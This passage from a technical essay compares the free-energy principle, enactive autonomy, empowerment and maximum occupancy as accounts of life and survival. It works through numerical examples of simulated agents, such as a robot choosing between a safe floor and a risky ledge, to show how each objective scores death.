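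López-Díaz and Gershenson also put closure first and Bayesian description second, and they deny that having a Markov blanket makes a system alive. *Bootstrapping Life-Inspired Machine Intelligence* (2026) likewise argues that processes such as autopoiesis generate an organism's boundary and that the blanket describes it. But it also claims that the blanket helps give the organism a rudimentary self, which a description can't do.

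### Steady states and history

Di Paolo and colleagues consider the steady state the most serious conflict. In their view, adaptivity changes a system's parameters, its laws or even the set of variables needed to describe it. A steady state requires the probability of each condition to stay constant, which generally isn't possible if the laws change.

An organism's dynamics can change so radically during its life that they settle into entirely new patterns. An infant who crawls learns to walk, and a caterpillar turns into a butterfly with a different body and different needs. According to Bogotá, the philosopher Matteo Colombo and Patricia Palacios argued in 2021 that the steady-state assumption excludes such changes, which they consider one of the most interesting features of living things.

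A defender could treat a whole life as one long steady state that includes both crawling and walking. The philosopher Andy Clark suggested something similar in 2017 to account for metamorphosis. Di Paolo and colleagues answer that all activities would then be routine, with a person moving between them at fixed long-run rates. That doesn't fit somebody who learns to drive once and is never a complete beginner again.

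Another option is to apply the principle only during stable periods. It would then not explain the transitions between them, when free energy need not fall and adaptivity matters most. Di Paolo and colleagues compare this to deducing the shape of the Earth from a theory that assumes it is flat. That assumption is often a good approximation, but the theory can't be used to determine when the approximation fails.

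They did allow that a version of the principle without steady states might change the situation. Bogotá points out that the path-based version does not rely on steady states, and that their critique doesn't address it. Friston and colleagues describe some systems in this version as having "Red Queen dynamics", after the Lewis Carroll character who has to keep running to stay in the same place. Such a system never stops changing but keeps its general form, which Bogotá thinks leaves room for an organism's history.

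This answers about half of the objection. The equations for paths can include a flow that changes over time, as Albarracin and Sakthivadivel's do, so a model could give a child different dynamics at six months and at two years. But the modeller has to specify the new flow, and has to list all the variables before calculating the probability of any path. Enactivists want to know how the child's own activity brings about the new dynamics.

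Bogotá also defends the steady-state assumption. An organism may head towards its typical states without ever reaching them, as the world keeps disturbing it. This is consistent with the mathematics, because the equation for the flow holds on the way to a steady state as well as in it. The defence would cover a person coping with repeated heat waves, but not the caterpillar, whose typical states are about to change. Bogotá accepts that a lifelong steady state is an oversimplification in the caterpillar's case, and suggests keeping the assumption for simple organisms such as bacteria.

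Kirchhoff's claim about adaptivity therefore looks weak. An adaptive organism reverses dangerous tendencies, whereas the flow describes whatever the system tends to do, even if it tends to freeze to death. A model of adaptivity would have to include the process that detects the danger and changes the outcome, and the free-energy principle doesn't require a system to have such a process.

### The world's part in the agent

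Di Paolo and colleagues think the world does much more than provide evidence, the role that the terms "sensory" and "active" encourage people to give it. A glass of water quenches thirst, which is different from informing someone that water is available. Weightlessness makes a cosmonaut's body less dense, rather than informing it that it should become so. The world also helps to set the standards by which an action succeeds or fails. A potter learns what counts as well-prepared clay by working with it, and only then can she tell by feel whether a lump is ready.

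A supporter can reply that "sensory" is just a label for any state through which the outside affects the inside. *Between pebbles and organisms* (van Es and Kirchhoff, 2021) applies it to the pressure and heat acting on a stone, so a modeller could also apply it to the intake of water. The potter is a harder case, because a model has to begin with a distribution that already specifies which observations are typical. Still, Di Paolo and colleagues regard this disagreement, like the one about blankets, as a challenge that further work might resolve. Both disagreements depend partly on how one defines "internal" and "external". Di Paolo and colleagues reserve "incompatibility" for the disagreement about the steady state, because resolving it would require one side to abandon a basic assumption.

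### Pebbles, beaches and flames

If everything that persists and has a Markov blanket minimises free energy, then so does a pebble. In Van Es and Kirchhoff's account of this example, the molecules at the pebble's surface are its sensory states, because water and other stones act on them. The molecules just beneath are active states, because they influence the outside through the surface, and the rest of the stone is internal. The pebble keeps its form, so one can describe it as inferring what lies around it. A biologist might reasonably conclude that this description explains nothing specific to life.

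Van Es and Kirchhoff consider several ways to exclude the pebble. Requiring active states doesn't exclude it, because the pebble has some. Friston's 2019 paper distinguishes active things from inert ones by their "information length", which is roughly the variety of states a thing moves through. A single pebble scores low on this measure, but a shingle beach scores higher because each of its stones responds differently to waves and weather, and a large enough beach might score as high as a bacterium.

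One could instead require that the system's steady state depend on exchanging matter and energy with its surroundings. Friston and a co-author distinguished a plant from a stone this way in 2007. This requirement excludes the pebble, which needs no supplies, but many non-living systems meet it. A candle flame, for example, lasts only as long as it gets wax and air. Friston excluded flames because he thought they had no Markov blanket, but that isn't a reason to think they aren't alive.

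Kirchhoff and colleagues had proposed another distinction in 2018, arguing that coupled pendulums perform "mere active inference", while organisms perform "adaptive active inference" because they can change how they interact with their environment. Van Es and Kirchhoff accept the distinction but think it describes something autonomous systems can do without explaining what makes them autonomous. They therefore adopt the enactive answer, that autonomy requires operational closure under precarious conditions.

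To apply the test to a pebble, they map four processes: the flow of the water, the presence of other stones, the pebble's movement along the riverbed, and the abrasion that shapes it. Flowing water moves the pebble, and moving among other stones wears it down. Abrasion doesn't enable any of the other processes, so the processes don't form the kind of loop found in a cell.

Precarious closure rules out pebbles, but a candle flame is harder to exclude. The flame's heat vaporises the wax and the vapour fuels the flame, so combustion and vaporisation enable each other, and both stop if either does. The flame therefore seems to be closed and precarious. An enactivist could still exclude it because it does nothing to correct a shortage of wax, but that adds adaptivity to the test, which means precarious closure alone is not enough to separate living things from non-living ones.

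Van Es and Kirchhoff also tried to express closure in terms of free energy and, by their own account, only partly succeeded. They give each process in a network its own blanket and put a larger blanket around the whole. If one process enables another, its active states largely determine the other's sensory states, so the dependent process encounters little surprise as long as the enabling process continues. Nested blankets aren't enough for closure, since a shingle beach is also a blanketed collection of blanketed things. Requiring the processes to influence each other doesn't solve this, because processes can also disrupt each other, and one can enable another that doesn't directly influence it.

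Precariousness also causes a problem for the model. When a process stops, the processes that depend on it receive very surprising inputs, so they should stop too, and the failure should spread until the whole network collapses. But real organisms often have more than one way of keeping a process going, and many survive losing one of them. Van Es and Kirchhoff conclude that the principle can reproduce only "a limited version of autonomy". The condition they borrowed distinguishes a cell from a pebble, but the free-energy description still applies to both.

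This is less of a problem for Bogotá, who doesn't expect the equations to identify living things. He rejects the idea of blankets organising themselves into larger blankets, because it treats part of a model as part of an organism. He also argues that tracking the environment isn't enough for cognition. A tree's rings track its age, but they don't present the world to anyone. On his account, organisms literally make sense of their surroundings, and we can describe them *as if* they were performing inference.

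Bogotá's combination is coherent and avoids most of the objections. It also relies on the enactive theory for nearly all of its explanation. He hopes the free-energy description will eventually connect the study of life and mind with the physics of non-living things, though he says nobody has developed this project yet.

### Identity as continual reconfiguration

Albarracin and Sakthivadivel try to distinguish a stone from a person using the free-energy principle itself. They treat identity as something a system constantly reconfigures, and resilience as what lets that identity survive disturbances. A system can resist a disturbance, return to its usual state, or settle into a new one.

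Resistance corresponds to precision, which is high when random fluctuations are weak. In the temperature example, halving the strength of the fluctuations without changing the flow would raise the action of staying at 39 °C for an hour from 0.8 to 1.6 nats, making the same departure from the expected path less probable. A stone is resilient in this way because it hardly departs from its path.

To represent a system that settles into a new state, they use the Ising model, a standard model of a magnet, in contact with a heat bath that serves as the blanket. As the bath heats up, the material's typical state can change abruptly, much as a real magnet loses its magnetism above a certain temperature. The model does show that one system can have more than one typical state. But a magnet isn't alive either, so the example has the same problem as the pebble. The equations also contain both states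 from the start, so the model doesn't help explain an organism that acquires new variables.

They conjecture that people are flexible because their bodies spread damage over many small parts. A person can bleed from many small vessels and survive, whereas a punctured cell dies immediately. In their model, the average state of a cluster of components encodes the system's estimate of something in its environment. The larger the cluster, the less the average changes when a few components fail.

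This explains how a system can tolerate damage, but nothing in the model replaces the components that fail. If 1% of the remaining components failed each day, a system that started with 100 would be down to about one after 458 days. Starting with 10,000 would only double that time, to 916 days. Organisms last much longer than their parts because they make new ones, and an account of identity as reconfiguration needs to include that.

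### The five questions

The free-energy principle gives these answers to the questions that empowerment faced:

1. Does it explain how the system is produced? No. The derivation starts with a thing that already exists, and the flow doesn't reveal whether that thing makes its own parts.
2. Does it explain how the boundary arises? No. A blanket can describe a boundary where the statistical conditions hold, but it doesn't build or repair one.
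3. Does it represent the threat of ceasing to exist? Only indirectly. Fatal states are improbable for a living thing, but the equations treat them as rare states rather than as the end of the system.
4. Does it grade approaches to the limit? It grades states by how unusual they are. This is a good guide to danger as long as an organism's usual states are healthy, and a bad one if it has been ill for a long time.
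5. Does the norm belong to the system or to its designer? Nobody has to impose one, because the distribution comes from the system's own behaviour, and here the principle does better than empowerment. But a system can't fail for long by a standard that consists of whatever it usually does, and a pebble meets that standard as well as a bacterium.

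## How active inference agents are given survival as a preference

A designer specifies an active inference agent's preferences by assigning probabilities to its observations. Survival affects the agent's calculations only through this preference distribution. The agent will try to keep running if the distribution assigns high probability to running, or to a goal that the agent can reach only while running.

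### Risk and ambiguity

An active inference agent chooses between policies, which are sequences of actions. For each policy *π* it predicts the states *s* and observations *o* that would follow, and calculates the expected free energy:

*G(π) = D[q(o|π) ‖ p(o)] + E[H(p(o|s))]*.

The first term, risk, is the KL divergence of the observations the agent predicts, *q(o|π)*, from the ones it prefers, *p(o)*. The second term, ambiguity, is the average uncertainty about what the agent would observe even if it knew the state of the world. Fog, for example, raises ambiguity. The agent sums both terms over every step up to its horizon. *Active Inference for Physical AI Agents* (de Vries, 2026) sketches a robot football team in which one player's view of the ball is blocked. The player moves to see better before committing to a play, because acting on a poor view has high ambiguity.

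The agent turns these scores into probabilities with the softmax function:

*P(π) = exp(−G(π)) / Σ exp(−G(π′))*,

where the sum runs over all the policies it is considering. Policies with low expected free energy become the most probable. Some agents then take the most probable action, and others draw one at random. Many versions also multiply *G* by a number called precision, which makes the agent more decisive, and take into account how well each policy explains what the agent has observed so far.

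One can rearrange the same quantity as

*G(π) = −E[ln p(o)] − expected information gain*,

where the gain is how much the agent expects its observations to tell it about the state of the world. In this form, ln *p(o)* plays the part that utility plays in economics, and the agent gets a bonus for learning something.

### The ledge with two outcomes

The robot that had to choose between a safe floor and a risky ledge can show what a preference for survival does. Each step on the ledge carries a 0.25 chance of a fall that switches the robot off for good. Suppose that there are only two outcomes, on and off, and that the observation always reveals which one has occurred. Ambiguity is then zero, so *G* is just the risk. If the designer sets the preferred probability of being off, *P(off)*, at 0.01, the risks for one step are

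floor: ln(1/0.99) = 0.010 nats
ledge: 0.75 ln(0.75/0.99) + 0.25 ln(0.25/0.01) = 0.596 nats.

The floor has the lower risk, so the robot stays there. Other values of *P(off)* give different results:

| *P(off)* | Risk on the floor (nats) | Risk on the ledge (nats) | Lower risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.010 | 0.596 | Floor |
| 0.10 | 0.105 | 0.092 | Ledge |
| 0.25 | 0.288 | 0 | Ledge |
| 0.50 | 0.693 | 0.131 | Ledge |

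At a *P(off)* of 0.25, the robot takes the ledge because it expects to be off a quarter of the time, which is exactly how often it falls from the ledge. More surprisingly, it still takes the ledge at 0.10, where it favours being on by nine to one. The choice switches at about 0.095.

The agent can prefer the ledge to the floor because it tries to match a distribution, not to get the best outcome as often as possible. Schwartenbeck, FitzGerald and colleagues (2013), in *Exploration, novelty, surprise, and free energy minimization*, split negative risk into expected utility and the entropy of the outcomes. At a *P(off)* of 0.10, the ledge has 0.549 nats less utility than the floor but 0.562 nats more entropy, because only the floor's outcome is certain. An agent that maximised utility alone would stay on the floor at any *P(off)* below 0.5. Schwartenbeck and colleagues regard the entropy term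 as a strength because it explains why people want more variety when buying chocolate bars than when buying cars, but it is a hazard for a robot on a ledge.

Replanning makes the hazard worse. At a *P(off)* of 0.25, the best policy over several steps is to step onto the ledge once and then return to the floor, which keeps the chance of being off at 0.25. But a robot that survives the step observes that it is on, plans again, and steps onto the ledge again. Its chance of still running after ten steps is 6%, although its preference distribution assigns 75% to being on.

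The rule for choosing actions also matters. Even with a *P(off)* of 0.01, the softmax function gives the ledge a probability of 36%, so a robot that sampled its policy from these probabilities would often go there. Multiplying *G* by a precision of 10 cuts this to 0.3%. A designer who wants a cautious robot therefore has to choose at least *P(off)* and the precision carefully.

### Where preferences come from

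Evolution is the usual explanation for an organism's preference for survival. Schwartenbeck and colleagues suggest that natural selection gave animals an aversion to dehydration and low blood sugar, and that experience adds further preferences. A machine's preferences normally come from its designer. De Vries hopes that engineers will one day have to specify only broad goals, such as what a cleaning robot should achieve, and that the robot will learn the rest of its model.

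He also thinks active inference has an advantage over reinforcement learning, in which an agent maximises a reward that a person designs. In active inference, the goals are part of the agent's model, so there is no separate reward to design, but somebody still has to specify the goals. Torresan, Kanai and Baltieri (2025), in *Prior preferences in active inference agents*, argue that writing a preference distribution amounts to designing a reward function, and this seems right. According to *Active inference on discrete state-spaces* (2020), one can recast any scheme that optimises an objective as minimising surprise, by making its optimal values the agent's preferences. The framework can therefore express any objective, so it does not by itself make an agent prefer survival.

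Learning is a possible third source, but an agent can't just learn to prefer whatever usually happens. *Active Inference and the Primacy of the ‘I Can’* gives the example of standing under a shower that is too hot. All the evidence supports the hypothesis that the water is burning you, and a good scientist would accept it. To stay unharmed, you have to treat that hypothesis as very improbable and turn the tap until it is false. Bruineberg therefore compares the brain to a "crooked scientist" determined to confirm the theory that it is alive. The brain's model has to be optimistic, so it must be learned in a better world than the average one. Parents and teachers arrange such a world for children, and an engineer has to show a robot how to do its task.

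In the ledge example, suppose an engineer instead fitted the preference distribution to the records of a fleet of robots, a quarter of which were off at any given time. The new robot would get a *P(off)* of 0.25 and would seek out falls.

Kiefer (2025), in *Intrinsic motivation as constrained entropy maximization*, points out that active inference doesn't require a separate preference distribution. Some versions use one model both to predict outcomes and to define preferences, so the agent prefers whatever the model predicts, averaged over the agent's possible actions. The engineer doesn't have to write a second distribution, but the model must be accurate enough for planning and optimistic enough to keep the agent out of danger.

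### Soft, hard and shaped preferences

Researchers have paid little attention to how the form of the preference distribution affects an agent's behaviour. Torresan and colleagues tested this on a three-by-three grid, where agents started in the top left corner and had to reach the bottom right. The agents always knew their location but had to learn what each move did. Each policy was a sequence of four moves, and six of the 256 possible policies reached the goal.

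The preferences differed in two ways. A hard preference put nearly all the probability on one cell, while a soft one spread it out, giving more to cells near the goal. A shaped preference changed at each step to mark out a route cell by cell, while an unshaped one specified only the final goal. Torresan and colleagues trained ten agents on each of the four combinations, for 200 episodes of five steps.

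All the agents with hard, shaped preferences reached the goal in every episode from the eighth onwards. Some agents with soft, shaped preferences still failed occasionally after the main period of learning. Without shaping, agents with either kind of preference learned more slowly, and their success rate dropped sharply around episode 50 before recovering. After that, at least 60% of them reached the goal in most episodes, and those with soft preferences did slightly better than those with hard ones. The agents without shaping also learned more about the grid and found all six routes, so they might cope better if a route were blocked.

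The agents without shaping came to rate some policies that missed the goal above policies that reached it, because they had rarely tried the ones that missed and didn't know where they led. A simplified example with invented numbers shows how. Suppose the preference is 0.92 for the goal and 0.01 for each of the other eight cells. The risk at each move is 4.61 nats if the agent is sure it will be in a particular one of those eight, but only 1.91 nats if it thinks all nine cells are equally likely. A policy that reaches the goal on its fourth move passes through three other cells first, for a total of 13.9 nats. A policy whose results are completely unknown totals 7.6 nats over the same four moves, so the agent rates it higher.

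This is the same effect that led the robot onto the ledge, except that here the entropy comes from the agent's ignorance instead of from random outcomes. The agents often succeeded anyway, because they chose each move by adding up the probabilities of all the policies that included it. They also learned where unfamiliar policies led by trying them. Learning this way is harmless on a grid, but it fails when bad policies are fatal, because the agent can't try again.

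### The dark-room problem

An agent that avoids surprise might be expected to find a dark, silent room and stay there. Friston, Thornton and Clark discussed this objection in *Free-Energy Minimization and the Dark-Room Problem* (2012). Sun and Firestone revived it in *The Dark Room Problem* (2020), directing it at predictive processing, a family of theories in which the mind's central aim is to minimise errors in its predictions. They argue that hunger wouldn't drive such a mind out of the room, because hunger in an empty room is easy to predict. They quote the philosopher Colin Klein, who imagined lying there with his eyes shut and correctly predicting that he would get hungrier and hungrier and then die.

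The usual reply to the dark-room problem is that surprise depends on the agent's own model. *Free-energy minimization in joint agent-environment systems* notes that people don't expect to spend long periods in dark rooms, though a bat might. Suppose the robot with a *P(off)* of 0.01 is in a dark room where its battery is certain to run out. Staying has a risk of 4.61 nats, while going to a charger has a risk of 0.010 nats, so the robot leaves. With a *P(off)* of 0.99, the two risks are swapped, and it stays until its battery runs out. Preferences therefore solve the problem only if they favor staying on.

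Sun and Firestone accept that on this reply the agent would leave the room, but they doubt that it explains why people leave. They compare it with the behaviourist B. F. Skinner's attempt to explain all behaviour by reinforcement. When people did things nobody rewarded, such as talking to themselves, Skinner said they were reinforcing themselves. The linguist Noam Chomsky objected that this was either false or so vague that it would fit any behaviour. The claim that people leave dark rooms because they predict they won't linger in them may have the same fault.

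Van de Cruys, Friston and Clark replied in *Controlled Optimism* by trying to give the predictions an independent basis. They argue that the body's expectation of adequate glucose is innate and persists even through a famine. People acquire other expectations by habit, or from parents and peers, and these can temporarily outweigh the innate ones, as in a hunger striker. Once a theorist has specified an organism, its surroundings and the expectations that follow from its conditions of viability, the rest of its behaviour has to follow from minimising long-term prediction error, or the theory is wrong.

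In their rejoinder, *Optimism and Pessimism in the Predictive Brain*, Sun and Firestone add an intravenous drip and a thermostat to the room, so that staying there satisfies every bodily need. They think people would leave even this "Homeostatic Room". Optimistic predictions about seeing friends or going on hikes could explain why, but Sun and Firestone argue that an optimistic prediction is just a prediction that you will get what you want. For an ascetic, that might be a day of solitary meditation. The explanation would then rely on desires, which predictive processing was supposed to replace.

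They also raise the case of someone who expects to drink too much on a night out and asks her friends to stop her. If people act to make their predictions come true, her prediction should make her drink more. An agent with a separate preference distribution avoids this problem because it can predict an outcome without preferring it. But the preference distribution then functions as a desire. That concession matters a good deal for a theory of the mind that recognises only predictions, though very little for an engineer. The versions with a single model, which Kiefer describes, have more trouble explaining the drinker's request.

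In *Curious Inferences*, Seth, Millidge and colleagues base another reply on curiosity, pointing to the information gain in expected free energy. An agent that wants to avoid surprise over the long run has to learn how the world works, so it will leave the room even if this brings more surprises at first. Sun and Firestone object that "the long run" could mean a day or a lifetime, so the theory can be made to fit almost any result. They also doubt that this kind of curiosity explains why a terminally ill patient would finally take an exciting trip, since the patient has so little time left to use what they learn.

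The reply from curiosity has a further weakness as an account of survival, because the curiosity that takes the robot out of the dark room also draws it towards the ledge. When the robot can observe its state perfectly, the information gain equals the entropy of the outcome. Stepping onto the ledge therefore gives it 0.562 nats of information about whether it falls, while the floor gives it none. Only a strong enough preference for being on keeps the robot off the ledge.

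### Whether a typed-in preference is the agent's own

A *P(off)* of 0.01 makes the floor the better choice, but it may still not be the robot's own norm in the enactive sense. Kiefer treats the preference distribution as a kind of intrinsic motivation because it is built into the agent, though he grants that in practice it works much like an ad hoc reward. But Barandiaran and colleagues count a fixed norm as an external constraint even when it is inside the agent's body. The designer could raise *P(off)* from 0.01 to 0.25 without altering the battery or the motors, and the robot would start walking onto the ledge even though it was as easy to destroy as before.

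A defender could answer that an outside origin can't disqualify the robot's preferences, because organisms didn't choose theirs either. Evolution supplied a bacterium's preferences, just as the engineer supplied the robot's. This is a good answer about origins, but the two kinds of preference are maintained differently. A bacterium's metabolism makes the molecules that steer it towards food, so if they steer it badly for long enough, the bacterium stops making them. The robot's preference is a number in a file, and nothing the robot does helps to maintain it.

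An agent's own norms need not favour survival. Hunger strikers act on their own norms against their bodily needs, and Bruineberg mentions the milder case of skipping dinner to finish a paper. Strengthening the robot's preference for staying on would therefore make it more cautious without making the preference any more its own.

Habits are a more promising source of norms that belong to the agent itself. Van de Cruys and colleagues hold that goals can gain precision when an agent repeats an action, and Barandiaran and colleagues allow for agents made of habits, as long as the habits are precarious and sustain one another. A robot whose preferences grew stronger with use and faded without it would come closer to having its own norms, because its activity would sustain them. But it might also form habits that threaten its survival, such as walking on the ledge.

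## How the two accounts represent death and where they recommend different actions

A dead agent neither acts nor senses, so an objective calculated from actions and observations has no inputs after death. But an agent that plans ahead has to compare futures, including some in which it dies, so its designer must give death a score. Empowerment and active inference score death differently, which can lead one agent into danger that the other avoids.

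### Three ways to model death

In McShaffrey and Beer's viability models, death removes the agent's variables, so it doesn't need a score. This is the most faithful of the three representations, because no dead agent still occupies a state. But the models only show which states lead to death, and give the agent no reason to avoid them. An engineer who wanted an agent to plan with such a model would have to decide what score to assign when the agent no longer exists.

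In the empowerment models, a dead agent stays in an absorbing state where its empowerment is zero bits, the same as that of a living agent that can't affect anything. In active inference, death is an improbable observation. Taken literally, this is odd, because a robot that is off observes nothing, and "off" describes what a bystander would see. A designer can avoid this by attaching the preference to states instead, for example by making an empty battery improbable, but the dead agent still occupies a state in the model.

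The designer of an active inference agent has to give death a preferred probability above zero. At zero, the KL divergence would be infinite for every policy with any chance of death, so if every action carried some danger, all policies would score the same. A probability above zero makes the penalty for death finite. With a *P(off)* of 0.01, the penalty for being off is 4.61 nats per step.

Zero is also the worst possible score under empowerment but the best under active inference. Empowerment can't be negative, so no living state scores worse than death. Active inference agents minimise risk and ambiguity, neither of which can fall below zero. If a modeller leaves the score for death at zero, an agent that maximises empowerment will tend to avoid death, but an active inference agent may seek it.

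### Empowerment as active inference without risk

Despite this difference, some supporters of active inference treat empowerment as part of their framework. *Sophisticated Inference* (2020), by Friston, Da Costa and colleagues, argues that most other objectives are special cases of active inference, obtained by ignoring some kind of uncertainty. Kiefer quotes its claim that empowerment is the special case "when all policies are equally risky".

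Kiefer supports the claim by rewriting empowerment so that it resembles a free energy, which physicists write as energy minus entropy. The mutual information between a policy *π* and the final observation *o* is *H(o) − H(o|π)*. Changing the sign gives

*−I(π;o) = H(o|π) − H(o)*.

The first term is the average surprisal of the observation given the policy, and it corresponds to energy. An agent lowers the whole quantity by making the result of each policy predictable while keeping the possible results varied.

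Kiefer's own formula uses the entropy of the policies, *H(π)*, where this one uses *H(o)*. In a world without noise, the two agree only if every policy leads to a different result. On the endless grid, choosing evenly among all 25 two-step sequences gives a policy entropy of 4.64 bits, but the entropy of the final cell is only 3.54 bits, because Kiefer's formula counts sequences that end in the same cell as separate options.

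The substitution doesn't undermine his main conclusion. He argues that an empowered agent has two of the drives found in active inference, which are to seek clear observations and to control where it ends up. He also notes that the rewritten quantity isn't a proper free energy, because its "energy" comes from the agent's predictions rather than from a generative model. The quantity therefore contains no preference distribution.

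Strictly, the claimed equivalence involves a broader quantity called generalised free energy, which is the average expected free energy of the policies minus the entropy of the distribution over them. If *N* policies have the same expected free energy *r*, the minimum generalised free energy is *r − ln N*. This minimum falls as *N* grows, so an agent that minimises generalised free energy has a reason to keep more policies available.

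The special case removes the preference for staying alive. For the robot choosing between the floor and the ledge, the two policies are equally risky only if *P(off)* is about 0.095. If *P(off)* is 0.01, the ledge is about 60 times as risky as the floor, so the special case doesn't apply. When it does apply, the agent may still avoid death, but only because death would take away its options. Kiefer accepts that active inference adds something here, and describes its agents as empowered agents that must also gather evidence for their model.

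### Surviving in order to keep moving

The maximum occupancy principle is a useful test case because its agents survive without a preference for survival or for control. Ramírez-Ruiz, Grytskyy and colleagues (2022), in *Complex behavior from intrinsic motivation to occupy future action-state path space*, propose that the goal of behaviour is to keep producing varied sequences of actions and states. On this view, food matters only because an agent needs energy to go on moving. The agent maximises

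*V = E[ Σ γᵗ (α H(action) + β H(next state)) ]*,

where *α* and *β* set how much each kind of variety counts, and *γ*, a number below 1, makes later steps count for less. They prove that entropy is the only smooth measure that gives rarer paths more credit and adds up from one step to the next.

Most of their experiments use *α* = 1 and *β* = 0, so only the variety of actions counts. Suppose an agent always has nine moves and nothing can harm it. Choosing among them at random is worth ln 9, or 2.20 nats, at each step. With a *γ* of 0.99, its whole future is worth 2.20/(1 − 0.99), or about 220 nats. A dead agent has only one action, staying where it is, and ln 1 is zero, so every step after death is worth nothing. This agent would therefore lose about 220 nats by making a fatal move.

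Ramírez-Ruiz and colleagues say that the principle implicitly includes a survival instinct. The strength of this instinct depends on *γ*, much as the caution of an empowered agent depends on its horizon. If the robot with four moves on the floor and 16 on the ledge stays where it is, its future is worth ln 4/(1 − *γ*) on the floor and ln 16/(1 − 0.75*γ*) on the ledge. The floor is worth more than the ledge only when *γ* is above 0.8.

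In one experiment, an agent lived in four connected rooms with food in a corner of each. It lost a unit of energy at every step and died when its energy ran out. The maximum occupancy agent explored all four rooms when it had plenty of energy and headed almost straight for food when it was running low. Ramírez-Ruiz and colleagues compared it with a food-seeking agent, which was rewarded for eating and spent most of its time near one food source. The food-seeking agent could take 45% of its actions at random and still live as long as the maximum occupancy agent. The maximum occupancy agent therefore stayed alive with far less caution than was possible.

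In another experiment, a simulated mouse had to leave its home to eat while a cat chased it. The mouse often led the cat around an obstacle and then doubled back to the food. It ran from the cat when it had plenty of energy, but when it was close to starving, it risked being caught in order to eat. An agent rewarded only for staying alive circled the obstacle clockwise up to 90% of the time, whereas the maximum occupancy agent used both directions about equally.

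### Whether death has zero entropy

The survival instinct depends on how the modeller counts a dead agent's actions. Ramírez-Ruiz and colleagues also tried rewarding an agent for choosing as randomly as possible among its available actions. A dead agent with one action can meet this standard as perfectly as a living agent with nine, so the resulting agent was indifferent to death, wandered at random and soon died. If the standard is instead a random choice among the same nine actions in every state, a dead agent falls short by ln 9 at each step, and the survival instinct returns. Ramírez-Ruiz and colleagues find it hard to justify including actions that the agent can't take.

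Kiefer objects more generally that death has zero entropy in these models because the modeller codes it as a state in which nothing happens. When a real organism dies, the boundary between it and its surroundings breaks down and its matter disperses, which raises entropy. An agent that maximises entropy should therefore seek death, unless the model already separates the agent from its environment and gives it a set of actions. Kiefer concludes that this separation acts as a hidden constraint, which serves the same purpose as the explicit preference distribution in active inference.

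His objection has less force when *β* is zero, because a decaying body adds nothing to the entropy of actions, but it is serious when *β* is positive. With *β* = 1, an agent with nine safe moves and predictable results receives 2.20 nats per step. If it died and its remains shifted at random among ten arrangements, it could receive 2.30 under the model.

An experiment with a simulated pet shows that such entropy can easily enter the score. The pet moved at random, and the agent could open or close the fence that confined it. With *β* = 0, the fence was open about half the time, but with *β* = 1 it was open almost always, because the pet's movements now counted towards the agent's score. A modeller who counts a pet's movements needs a reason to exclude those of the agent's own remains. Seeking state entropy can also shorten an agent's life in these models. In another experiment, the controls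 of a cart with a hinged pole failed at random on one half of its track. Carts with a higher *β* spent more time on that half, which in some settings greatly reduced their life expectancy.

Viability theory treats the entropy of death in a third way. In McShaffrey and Beer's models, a dead agent has no variables left, so it has no entropy, and its dispersing remains belong to the environment. But McShaffrey and Beer also have to separate the agent from its environment before they can say when it dies. This supports Kiefer, because none of these objectives can favour the agent's survival until someone has specified what the agent is.

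### Experiments with all three objectives

*Empowerment, Free Energy Principle and Maximum Occupancy Principle Compared* (Moreno-Bote and Ramirez-Ruiz, 2023) tested the three objectives in a grid world and on a cart with a pole. Agents using empowerment or free energy kept to a small set of states and actions, while maximum occupancy agents kept exploring.

Ramírez-Ruiz and colleagues made the same kind of comparison in a four-room world, where the empowerment agent looked five steps ahead and the active inference agent looked 200 steps ahead. The empowerment agent went back and forth between the food and the centre of a room, from which it could reach the most places. A very slight preference for the food's location was enough to keep the active inference agent there.

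The cart counted as dead if its pole tilted more than 36 degrees or the cart reached the end of its track. The empowerment and active inference agents kept the pole near upright, while the maximum occupancy agent swung it from side to side, which Ramírez-Ruiz and colleagues compare to dancing.

They also prove that active inference can amount to a pure survival drive. Suppose every action has only one possible result, and the agent prefers all living states equally and gives death a much lower probability. Then no policy gains from the entropy of its results, so over a long enough future the agent behaves like one that earns a point for every step it stays alive. The proof doesn't cover the ledge, where falls are random.

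Kiefer objected that these agents could observe everything about their world, so the ambiguity term in active inference had no effect. Mylonas and Moreno-Bote (2026), in *Belief-Based Maximum Occupancy Principle and Active Inference*, removed this limitation. Their agents lived on a five-by-five grid with food sources in two opposite corners, and could tell whether a source had food only by standing on it. Each step used one unit of energy, a meal supplied 15, and an agent could store at most 30.

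The active inference agents gave equal preference to all states except having no energy. At a precision of 10, they survived for 4,883 steps on average and hardly ever left one food source. At a precision of 0.5, they explored most of the grid but survived for 539 steps. At 0.8, they survived about as long as the maximum occupancy agents, but made 3.8 trips between the two food sources per thousand steps, compared with 13.3, and spent 41% of their time on food, compared with 26%. Mylonas and Moreno-Bote conclude that maximum occupancy combines exploration with survival, whereas under active inference more of one means less of the other.

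That conclusion depends partly on the score they gave death. They set the preferred probability of having no energy at one in a million, which costs 13.8 nats. Because death is permanent, the cost should recur at every later step, and with their *γ* of 0.99 it comes to about 1,382 nats. They tested three values for this total:

| Total cost of death (nats) | Implied preference for death, relative to other states | Behaviour |
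|---|---|---|
| 0 | Equal | At precisions up to about 2.5, the agent rates near-starvation above being full |
| 100 | 0.37 | The agent avoids death but still explores |
| 1,382 | One in a million | The agent lives much longer, in a much smaller part of the grid |

The agent in the first row probably favors starvation because of ambiguity. While it is alive and away from the food, it incurs a penalty at every step for not knowing whether any is there, and dying ends these penalties without adding one. At high precisions, the choice of total made little difference.

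Mylonas and Moreno-Bote say they used 100 for their main results because it produced the most informative behaviour. With that value, the agents in the close comparison at a precision of 0.8 treated death as far less bad than their stated preference implies. Mylonas and Moreno-Bote also present maximum occupancy's lack of tuning as an advantage, but coding death as a single repeated action is a modelling choice too. It works without adjustment because a living agent's action entropy can't fall below zero.

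The study found empowerment broadly similar to active inference because its agents also stayed near one food source. But the empowerment agents looked only five steps ahead, and the two sources were eight steps apart. Looking ten steps ahead would have meant comparing about 9.8 million action sequences instead of 3,125.

The similarity also comes in large part from the environments chosen. An upright pole is both furthest from falling and easiest to steer in either direction, and an agent near food is both safe from starvation and able to keep moving. Testing whether an agent is protecting its life or its options requires an environment where the two conflict.

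### The ledge and the sealed room

The robot's choice between the floor and the ledge is one such world. Another is a sealed room with guaranteed power, where permanent clamps hold the robot still. The robot will keep running, but nothing it does will ever affect what it senses. With a one-step horizon and a *P(off)* of 0.01, the scores are:

| Situation | Empowerment (bits) | Risk (nats) |
|---|---|---|
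| Open floor | 2 | 0.010 |
| Ledge | 3 | 0.596 |
| Sealed room | 0 | 0.010 |
| Switched off | 0 | 4.61 |

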